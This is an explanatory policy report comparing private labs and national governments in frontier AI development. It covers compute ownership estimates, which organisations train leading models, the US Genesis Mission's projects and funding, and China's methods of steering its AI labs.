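# Private Labs and National Governments in Frontier AI Development

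## What it means for a company or a state to lead AI development

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best-known organisations that train such models, called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are private in that they are companies or parts of companies, not arms of a state. Governments buy their models, fund some of the research and restrict chip exports, and in 2026 the US government intervened in the release of particular models. Some people want governments to go further and lead development themselves, arguing that companies race one another and cannot keep out foreign spies. Others expect a state-run effort to be slow or to give too few people too much power.

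The disagreement is largely about whether a state could run a frontier lab at all, and how state leadership would affect the spread of dangerous models, agreements between rival states, and domestic regulation. These questions have no clear answers while "lead" can mean several different things, so this section begins with the parts of AI development that a company or state could lead.

### What a frontier model takes

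*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), names three main inputs to modern AI: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, measured in chips, arithmetic operations or electrical power. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report.

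Those operations run on specialised chips in very large data centres. According to *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. It draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI also estimates that Google DeepMind alone had use of between 1 million and 2.5 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The wide range suggests that outsiders know little about the true figure.

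Only a small part of this compute goes into the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data generation and models it never released. A competitor who finds out which ideas worked can therefore skip most of the expense. Running a model for customers, called inference, is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Those estimates rest on press reports, but the two compute figures add up to nearly the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later recorded for compute and infrastructure that year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s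 IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion.

Labs employ comparatively few people, but their ideas matter more than their number suggests. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to the company filing cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Of the inputs to AI development, labs have the least exclusive control over data, since they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

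### Model weights and why copying them matters

Training produces a file of numbers, called model weights, that encode everything the model has learned. RAND (2024) treats the weights as the asset most worth guarding because they embody all the inputs to training. A rival needs chips, data and algorithms to reproduce a model from scratch, but can use a stolen copy with only enough compute to run it and the model's architecture (the structure set before training, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights). RAND compared the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both figures date from 2024, but they show that running a copy can cost far less than training a model. Whoever holds a copy can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

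The weights file is large, on the order of terabytes, so defenders have some chance of noticing a theft in progress, but they cannot reverse a completed theft. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Developers of open-weight models deliberately publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody gains anything by guarding a particular copy.

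Know-how is harder to contain. It sits in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it can leak through a casual conversation or a visible screen. Stolen know-how helps a rival that has the chips to train its own models, whereas stolen weights give it only one existing model.

### Five meanings of leadership

With the inputs in view, "who leads?" breaks up into five questions:

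1. Who owns the lab?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who owns the compute?
4. Who decides what the lab trains and when it releases the result?
5. Who gets to use the model?

A single actor can own a programme, pay for it, set its aims and keep the product, as the US government did in the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In frontier AI, these roles are usually split among different actors, and Anthropic in mid-2026 is a strong example.

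Anthropic is a private company, yet even its ownership and control are separate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a trust that has no financial interest in the company but will generally elect a majority of the board. The founders will hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The company's money comes from customers and from investors, who had put in $141.1 billion by June 2026. Much of its compute belongs to other companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029.

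Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By early June there were reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Some caution is needed because the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays those reports second-hand.

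Anthropic often decides alone what to train and release. It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). In June, however, the Trump administration ordered the company to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and the related, publicly available Fable 5 (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Amazon's cloud division, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, had reportedly raised the alarm with officials. Anthropic, working largely on other companies' machines, was reportedly serving an intelligence agency while the government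 set conditions on who else could have the model. According to the Cairo Review, it remains unclear who had the authority to decide on release.

The fourth question usually matters most for nonproliferation, treaties and regulation. Development is therefore state-led when a government decides which frontier models a lab trains, how the lab secures them and who may use them, regardless of who owns the lab.

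### The range of arrangements

Frontier AI development can be organised in ways that range from ordinary private business to a project shared by several governments. At the private end, labs are subject to the same contract, copyright and liability law as other firms, and no rule applies specifically to building frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the United States in roughly these terms. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) An executive order once required developers of large models to share safety-test results with the government, but its repeal removed the only binding federal rule specific to frontier development.

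Under regulation, companies still choose what to build, but they have legal duties such as running tests, reporting incidents or meeting security standards. Private bodies can also provide the oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government authorise several such bodies, which would compete on cost and technical standards and which labs would join voluntarily. A much stricter form of regulation would let the state block a model's release with a court's approval. CNA reports that Anthropic suggested a version of this to California's governor in October 2026, under which officials could seek a court order if a review found a serious danger to the public.

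A state can go further by controlling private labs without owning them, through contracts, orders, reviews and pressure. Many writers call this soft nationalization. The Cairo Review expects it to deepen in the United States in stages. Officials would first gain visibility through reporting rules and model evaluations, then a say over risky deployments and any release of weights. Classified development streams and government priority in the allocation of chips and power would come later. An outright takeover would become a serious option only if these measures fell short, or after a crisis. The executive order of June 2026 belongs near the start of this sequence, since it sets up a voluntary 30-day channel for giving federal evaluators access to models before release. The channel may be less voluntary than it sounds, because executives at several labs reportedly now regard early access as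 expected of them. China's government starts from a stronger position. It already has model registration, procurement, compute allocation and partnerships with state-owned firms, so it has less need to seize labs.

Under public shareholding, the state owns part of a company. The US government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading labs. Anthropic issues non-voting stock mainly to its strategic business partners, while the founders' special share carries votes but no profits. A government's stake could likewise bring only income or only votes, depending on the class of share. A state with a large passive shareholding may therefore decide less than one that owns nothing but can stop a release by order, so the six arrangements cannot be strictly ranked by how much control they give the state.

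A national project is a single government-led effort that concentrates a country's frontier work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways a government could create one: nationalize existing developers (transfer the companies or their assets to state ownership), build its own project, or partner with private firms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that a centralised project under direct government control would not require literal nationalization, though the practical result could be similar. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a successful national project would also be expected to prevent unauthorised development, for instance by absorbing friendly projects and blocking adversaries.

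In a multinational project, several governments share the lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership, and argues that this would be less secure than a national project but more secure than a company. The paper lists only three options for the West: big technology companies, national governments and an allied project. This division seems too coarse, because Anthropic in June 2026 does not clearly fit any of the three. It was still a company, but it could not decide for itself who abroad could use its models.

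### Why nonproliferation and regulation might depend on who leads

Nonproliferation means preventing additional states or groups from obtaining a dangerous capability. The term comes from nuclear policy. A 1968 treaty commits most states never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects their civilian facilities. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, whether by inspection or by tracking chips and data centres. Regulation, as distinct from a treaty, is the binding rules a government imposes on those who build or deploy AI within its own jurisdiction.

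The number of actors matters to all three. Each frontier lab holds weights that could be stolen or that it could choose to publish. Merging the labs would leave fewer sites to guard and fewer parties for a regulator or inspector to watch, but a single break-in could then expose all of a country's frontier weights. The number of projects worldwide might not fall either, since one country's national project gives its rival a reason to start its own.

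Companies and states also have different motives. Companies answer to shareholders and have limited cash, which pushes them to release products quickly, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that they do not bear the full consequences of the risks they create. The same paper finds that the hope of national advantage puts pressure on national projects to hurry too. A state may also want the capabilities that nonproliferation aims to contain. For example, an intelligence agency may want to use a model that is good at breaking into networks, while a company that discovers this ability in its model has a liability problem.

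Secrecy helps protect AI development from spies but makes outside oversight harder. At the top two of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define, a lab would need isolated facilities with shielding against electronic emissions, personnel vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel. They doubt that a company could manage all of this without government help. The same measures also keep out foreign inspectors, legislators and the press. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its risk factors, which fill more than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus. A classified project would not have to make such disclosures to investors.

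A government also has authority over the companies on its territory, though they can challenge its decisions. When the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company won one challenge in a California court and lost another in Washington, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A government can bind labs abroad only through their own governments. Because only states sign treaties, a government can promise a rival only as much restraint as it can impose at home. Direct control of the labs would increase that power, but it would also make the executive both developer and regulator, so any independent check would have to come from the legislature, the courts or another country's inspectors.

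## Who owns the computing power and trains the leading models

Companies own most of the world's AI computing power and train nearly all of the best-known models. In 2019, by contrast, the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which scientists in many fields shared. By March 2025, the most powerful was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with over fifty times Summit's performance. It belonged to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI.

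No official register records who owns AI chips. Researchers have estimated ownership by listing the machines they can find and by tracing chip sales to their buyers. The two methods have different weaknesses but give broadly similar results, which makes the estimates more credible.

### Counting the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study that Epoch AI helped to produce, has the fullest public list of AI supercomputers. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus with chips suited to training AI and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases like "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model then extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which produced about 2,500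 candidates for the researchers to check by hand. They also took machines from existing lists, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. The final list has 501 systems from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones.

Pilz and colleagues classed a system as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or university did. Systems with owners from both sectors counted as mixed, as did private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

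The performance of industry's leading computing systems rose 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for leading public systems. At those rates, the ratio of industry to public performance grows about 1.4-fold a year, or nearly sixfold over five years. The growth rates are uncertain. The ends of the study's 90% ranges that favour industry least give only a doubling of the ratio in five years, while those that favour it most give almost a twentyfold increase. Both extremes are unlikely, and industry's systems grow faster than public ones in either case.

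Public systems were larger at the start of the period, so part of industry's faster growth was catching up. By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance. Companies also built many more machines. A government usually builds a few for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve millions of users.

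These figures come from a very incomplete list. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it holds only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of the compute at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 10% at Amazon's cloud division and none at Apple. These gaps seriously undermine any ranking of companies but do little to weaken the main finding, because governments tend to publicise their machines and companies often keep quiet about theirs. If the list included every public system in the world, the public sector's 15% of the list would be only 1.5–3% of world capacity. The real figure is probably between that and 15%.

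### Following the chips to their buyers

Chip sales can help show who owns the computing power, because sellers publish revenue figures even when buyers disclose nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a dataset, launched in April, that starts from the number of leading AI chips supplied by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many each owner has. The chips totalled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

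Most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself, and Meta held about a tenth. xAI's two Colossus sites had computing power equivalent to about 550,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 3% of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers and a smaller share than they used to have.

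That leaves about a fifth for everyone else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the dataset places the US national laboratories in this group, along with businesses that buy their own machines and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The smaller cloud companies are probably the most important of these. Governments outside China therefore own most likely a small part of that fifth, which is consistent with the list of machines.

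The two methods disagree more about China. Pilz and colleagues put its share of performance at about 15% in March 2025, while the later estimate from chip sales puts it at 5%. China's share may have fallen between the two estimates, because American companies were buying chips quickly. But part of the gap must come from the methods, since one counts known machines by location and the other counts chips by who bought them through official channels. The 5% therefore leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate of over 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, with a wide margin of error, but China would need millions to come close to the American hyperscalers.

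Sovereign AI means government-backed compute, models or data intended to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Nvidia uses the term for investments in compute that governments other than the American one support or help to arrange, and such projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than states appear to own most of them. Some projects have both public and private elements. For example, the Emirati company G42 is to build a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that several US companies are to help operate, so Epoch AI's list of supercomputers classes it as both public and private. Government backing or funding for such a project is therefore poor evidence that the government owns the chips.

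Companies will probably extend their lead, judging by their spending. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to a count made after their first-quarter results and reported by Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon has since raised its own plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). These sums cover land, buildings and equipment for other purposes as well as AI chips. Still, El Capitan cost about $600 million, which the four companies spend roughly every seven hours at $725 billion a year. Governments might be able to afford more than they have bought so far, so this comparison doesn't show whether a state could match the companies.

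### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Google and Meta own huge fleets of chips, but they divide them between their frontier labs and other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Google also rents out much of its fleet. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents. The usage figures are the middle of wide ranges.

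| Company | Compute owned | Compute its frontier lab used |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1.58 million |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | about 550,000 | 615,000 |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 31% of all the AI compute sold by then. Their share of the compute in operation was higher, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that share at probably under half. The rest went to users and applications such as other cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems and scientific models.

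A few labs may come to control much more of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. If two labs began with a fifth of the world's computing power and kept growing at those rates, they would have two-fifths after about two and a half years and around four-fifths after five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation. Today, a government that wanted to watch or steer frontier work and knew the location of every large data centre would still have to find out which ones were training frontier models. That would become easier if a few labs used most of the computing power.

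### The largest private and public sites

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The largest government-owned equivalent is harder to name, but a state-owned Chinese machine, LineShine, leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. LineShine, at the National Supercomputer Center in Shenzhen, drew 42.22 megawatts in the ranking's test, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

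LineShine is a weak candidate, however, because it has no specialised AI chips. The TOP500 test has machines solve linear equations with very precise 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Specialised AI chips are much faster at this less precise arithmetic. On a mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, TOP500 ranked LineShine only fourth in June. Machines with similar scores on the linear equations can therefore differ greatly in their speed at AI work. Two older machines, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, have similar scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at the 8-bit arithmetic that some AI work now uses.

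El Capitan, in second place, is the better comparison. It drew an average of 29.69 megawatts in the test, whereas the Colossus 2 figure is for capacity. Pilz and colleagues convert average power to capacity by multiplying by 1.5 and adding about a tenth for cooling and other overheads. By that method, El Capitan would need about 49 megawatts at its peak, and Colossus 2 has about 19 times that capacity.

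The gap in computing power seems to be larger still. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's computing power, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, together had 2.12 million, according to Epoch AI's count in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). The larger of the two must therefore have at least 1.06 million, which is about 24 times El Capitan's total. The gap would have been about eightfold if it had grown from its March 2025 level at the earlier rate of 1.4 times a year.

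A newer government system could be running without appearing in the ranking, because owners choose whether to submit their machines, but it would have to be about ten times the size of El Capitan to reach even half the power capacity of Colossus 2. There is also little sign of public computing catching up elsewhere. Only 27 new systems entered the November list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and none of the top ten changed. According to ITPro, TOP500 attributes this to shortages of memory and other components caused by AI companies' purchases.

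### Who trains the leading models

Industry's share is even larger when measured by the number of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, counts 95 notable models in 2025, of which industry produced 87, or 91.6%. Five came from collaborations between industry and academia, one from academia alone and two from other organisations. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

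The survey has no category for government. A model from a government laboratory would presumably fall under "other", so governments probably produced at most two of the models on their own. Universities complicate this count a little, since many are state institutions. Tsinghua University in Beijing helped develop four of the models, more than any other university.

The survey takes its "notable" models from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Models qualify through a technical advance, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list can include small models and omit large ones that attracted little notice. The largest training runs are a better guide to the frontier, and companies dominate them at least as much. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models on record in early 2025, measured by compute. They also cite research finding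 that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

A government that wanted its own frontier lab would have to hire researchers, but there are no good figures on who employs them now. Stanford HAI breaks down AI researchers and developers by country, education, gender and speciality, but not by whether they work for a company, a university or a state. It finds that the United States still has more of them than any other country, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Model counts don't show where researchers work either, because a university department may train many people and publish many papers without ever having the chips for a notable model.

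### What the ownership figures miss

Secret government systems are the most obvious gap. Classified clusters can't be found by searching public web pages, but chip sales put a rough limit on how large such systems could be. If an agency bought ordinary Nvidia chips, the purchase would add to Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch AI would most likely count it in the fifth of world compute that belongs to none of the large owners it lists. A secret system of a million H100-equivalents would take up about a quarter of that remainder, and smaller cloud companies already account for much of it. So an intelligence agency might well own something bigger than El Capitan, but it seems unlikely that one could own as much compute as Google unnoticed. This reasoning would fail if the agency used chips from a supplier that Epoch AI does not track.

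Governments can also rent compute from cloud companies. Researchers at public universities do the same, although Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips at a time can be too expensive for them, even for short periods. Ownership figures don't show this use, or renting between rival labs. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so Anthropic now uses compute that is counted as a competitor's. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figure for China.

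In China, the line between company and state is unclear. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to buyers in mainland China. It does not imply government ownership or separate private firms from state-owned ones. The supercomputer study has a similar weakness, because its definitions would seem to count a state-owned telecoms operator as private since it is a company. State money also reaches private firms. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The 80% figure for industry may therefore overstate how much compute is beyond a government's direct reach, but China's share of the total is too small for this to change the overall result.

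Control is the hardest thing to measure. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, and the legal arrangements can be complicated. For example, outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres, and a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan. A cloud company does not usually decide what its customers train, but it can refuse to renew a contract, which gives it power over a lab with few other providers to turn to.

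A government can also control access to AI chips without owning any. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and American firms design most of them, which lets the US government decide which countries may buy them. When it tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI, which bases the comparison on the chips' rated speed rather than their performance in practice. The US government had changed what Chinese labs could train on, an effect that figures for public ownership don't show.

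## What national AI programmes build and pay for

Many governments run national AI programmes, which use public money or direction to build models, computing power or research capacity. Governments own few of the world's AI chips and train almost none of its leading models. They may contribute cash, chips, a site or data to a programme, or act as a customer, but they seldom contribute a model. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, use very different methods, while most other governments buy American equipment.

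### The Genesis Mission

President Trump began the largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI, but the mission has a narrower goal of speeding up science. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs it, wants to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he said the country spends about $1 trillion a year on that work.

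Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the Genesis Mission overall, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*. Wright's department must build a platform that connects researchers to the national laboratories' supercomputers, datasets and AI tools. The executive order also calls for scientific foundation models (general models that users adapt to particular tasks) trained on federal data, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* reports.

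The Genesis Mission is organised around "challenges". The Energy Department set 26 in February 2026, and the list grew to 33 in July, when other agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. They include fusion power, childhood cancer, water forecasting and the design of nuclear weapons components. None is to build a general-purpose model to compete with those of the frontier labs. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal rather than 26.

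In July the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. In one project, Los Alamos National Laboratory leads work on an AI system for testing nuclear fuel, as MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports. The teams get access to the national laboratories' computers and to AI models that companies provide. The July announcement did not guarantee funding, because the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw.

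Most of these are small first-phase projects that will compete for larger awards. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about a tenth to reach the second phase, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article also reports that some scientists think the nine-month first phase is too short for basic research. In October the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 second-phase projects and chose six more for the first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The department now counts 297 projects. The July and October selections total 296, and the other is probably GridFM 2.0, an electricity-grid project that the department had announced separately.

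### What the mission costs and who pays

Published totals for the mission range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $5 billion, mainly because they measure different things.

| Sum | Who provides it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | Energy Department | Awards to build the platform |
| $294 million | Energy Department | The call for applications that led to the 278 projects |
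| More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Awards, funding calls and planned spending |
| $2.5 billion | Companies and other partners | Mostly computing, access to models and other help in kind |
| $1.2 billion | Nobody so far | A budget request that both chambers of Congress rejected |

The figure of more than $5 billion comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which describes it as commitments from agencies across the government. Skinner, writing for the research-policy organisation SSTI, reports that the 278 projects share up to $5 billion, which would be about $18 million each. The call for applications offered only $294 million, or about $1 million per project, so Skinner seems to have applied the government-wide total to one department's awards.

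Much of the $5 billion is planned for future years. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, expects to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, together close to a third of the total. The National Science Foundation's largest contribution is $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories that scientists can program remotely.

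It is also unclear how much of the money is new. According to IFP, most of the Energy Department's share comes from its regular budget and pays to continue work that its Office of Science already funded. A 2025 spending law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. The White House then asked Congress for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Both chambers refused, and a Senate committee's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress had not settled the matter by late November, and Gil said a lack of money was limiting the mission.

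Company contributions have grown faster. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners in July, and by November FedScoop put the total at $2.5 billion, which presumably includes the earlier commitments. Huxiu reports that Microsoft promised $40 million in cloud services and computing credits and $20 million in engineering help, and that IBM promised $50 million in access to quantum computers. Such pledges are hard to compare with cash because a company sets the price of its own services and may spend much less to provide them.

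Even the largest of these totals is small by the standards of frontier AI. The federal $5 billion is roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, but it is spread over several years and many agencies, for work ranging from telescope data to veterans' health records.

### The national laboratories' machines and models

Lux, the first supercomputer dedicated to the Genesis Mission, opened to scientists in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs it. It has just over 4,000 AI chips from the American chipmaker AMD, which also paid part of the cost, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. About half of the machine's time goes to the mission and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, so the mission has the equivalent of about 2,000 chips. Based on rated speed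 at 8-bit arithmetic, the whole machine is equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s, or about 1% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Argonne, near Chicago, has much larger plans. In October 2025 it announced two systems with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. In July 2026 the laboratory was still asking companies how they might help to build and finance a centre with 100,000 chips. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion, which Argonne expects to come from private investors. The centre matches Solstice in size, site and chip supplier, so it is probably the same plan in a new form.

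If private investors do pay, the state's main contributions will be land, scientific data and a group of likely users. Outside organisations could also reserve some of the centre's capacity. Even if each chip counted as two or three H100s, the centre would have at most about a quarter of the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Because of the gap in spending, IFP suggests that the department may do more good by coordinating others and reducing their risks than by trying to lead in AI computing.

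The mission also produces models, again with a company doing much of the work. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme of open-weight models for science. Arcee AI, an American company that specialises in open-weight models, leads development of the first, Genesis-Science-1, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material and expertise.

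The Department of Energy has asked outside organisations for scientific text, code and structured data for the early stages of training. For the later stages it wants worked examples by experts, research software and tasks with checkable answers, so that training can reward correct work. Few companies have good collections of such material for specialised fields such as fusion or particle physics, so it is one of the more useful things a government laboratory can offer. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and uses only some of them for any given piece of text. Genesis-Science-1 may prove very good at scientific computing without coming near the frontier as a general-purpose model.

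The laboratories have other model projects too. One consortium is to build "self-improving" models for science and engineering, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Experts from all 17 laboratories are also working on a shared library of models and agents, according to the department's *Models Team Fact Sheet*. For general-purpose models, however, the mission relies on the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are among at least 24 organisations that have signed memorandums with the department. Members contribute computing power, use of their models or expertise, and in return they get access to government data, facilities and scientists. IFP supports the arrangement provided that publicly funded scientists gain private resources and know-how, because the public side will fall further behind if it mainly hands over data and money.

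### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government has less need of a single flagship programme because it has many ways of influencing companies it doesn't own. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and says the government sets the direction through national plans. Its AI Plus policy promotes the use of AI throughout industry, services, science and public administration, so a lab that wants official favour has good reason to build products for those uses.

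State-owned companies provide some of the resources for China's AI programme. SASAC, the commission that oversees the central government's companies, has pushed them to expand their computing capacity, support groups of firms that apply AI in particular industries, and work with open-source developers. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) mentions government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and national monitoring and dispatch, which would presumably let officials direct work to data centres with spare capacity. A private lab short of chips may find it hard to refuse the state's compute, whatever conditions come with it.

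The government also buys AI products, and companies must register their models with the authorities. Officials can therefore reward a cooperative lab with contracts and delay the products of an uncooperative one. They can also put pressure on labs through cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal guidance. National laboratories and supercomputing centres play a supporting role. The state-owned LineShine supercomputer has no specialised AI chips, but partnerships between private labs and national laboratories are one tool officials could use more if they wanted tighter control.

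The Cairo Review argues that an outright takeover could damage the labs the government relies on. A frontier lab needs elite engineers, paying customers, contact with researchers abroad and freedom to try new designs quickly. Engineers could leave a nationalised lab for other firms, and managers might try to please officials instead of users. Extra state compute wouldn't necessarily make up for these losses. Chinese policy documents seem to reflect the same worry, since they stress pay reform, attracting talent and support for private firms, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the private sector's place in the economy.

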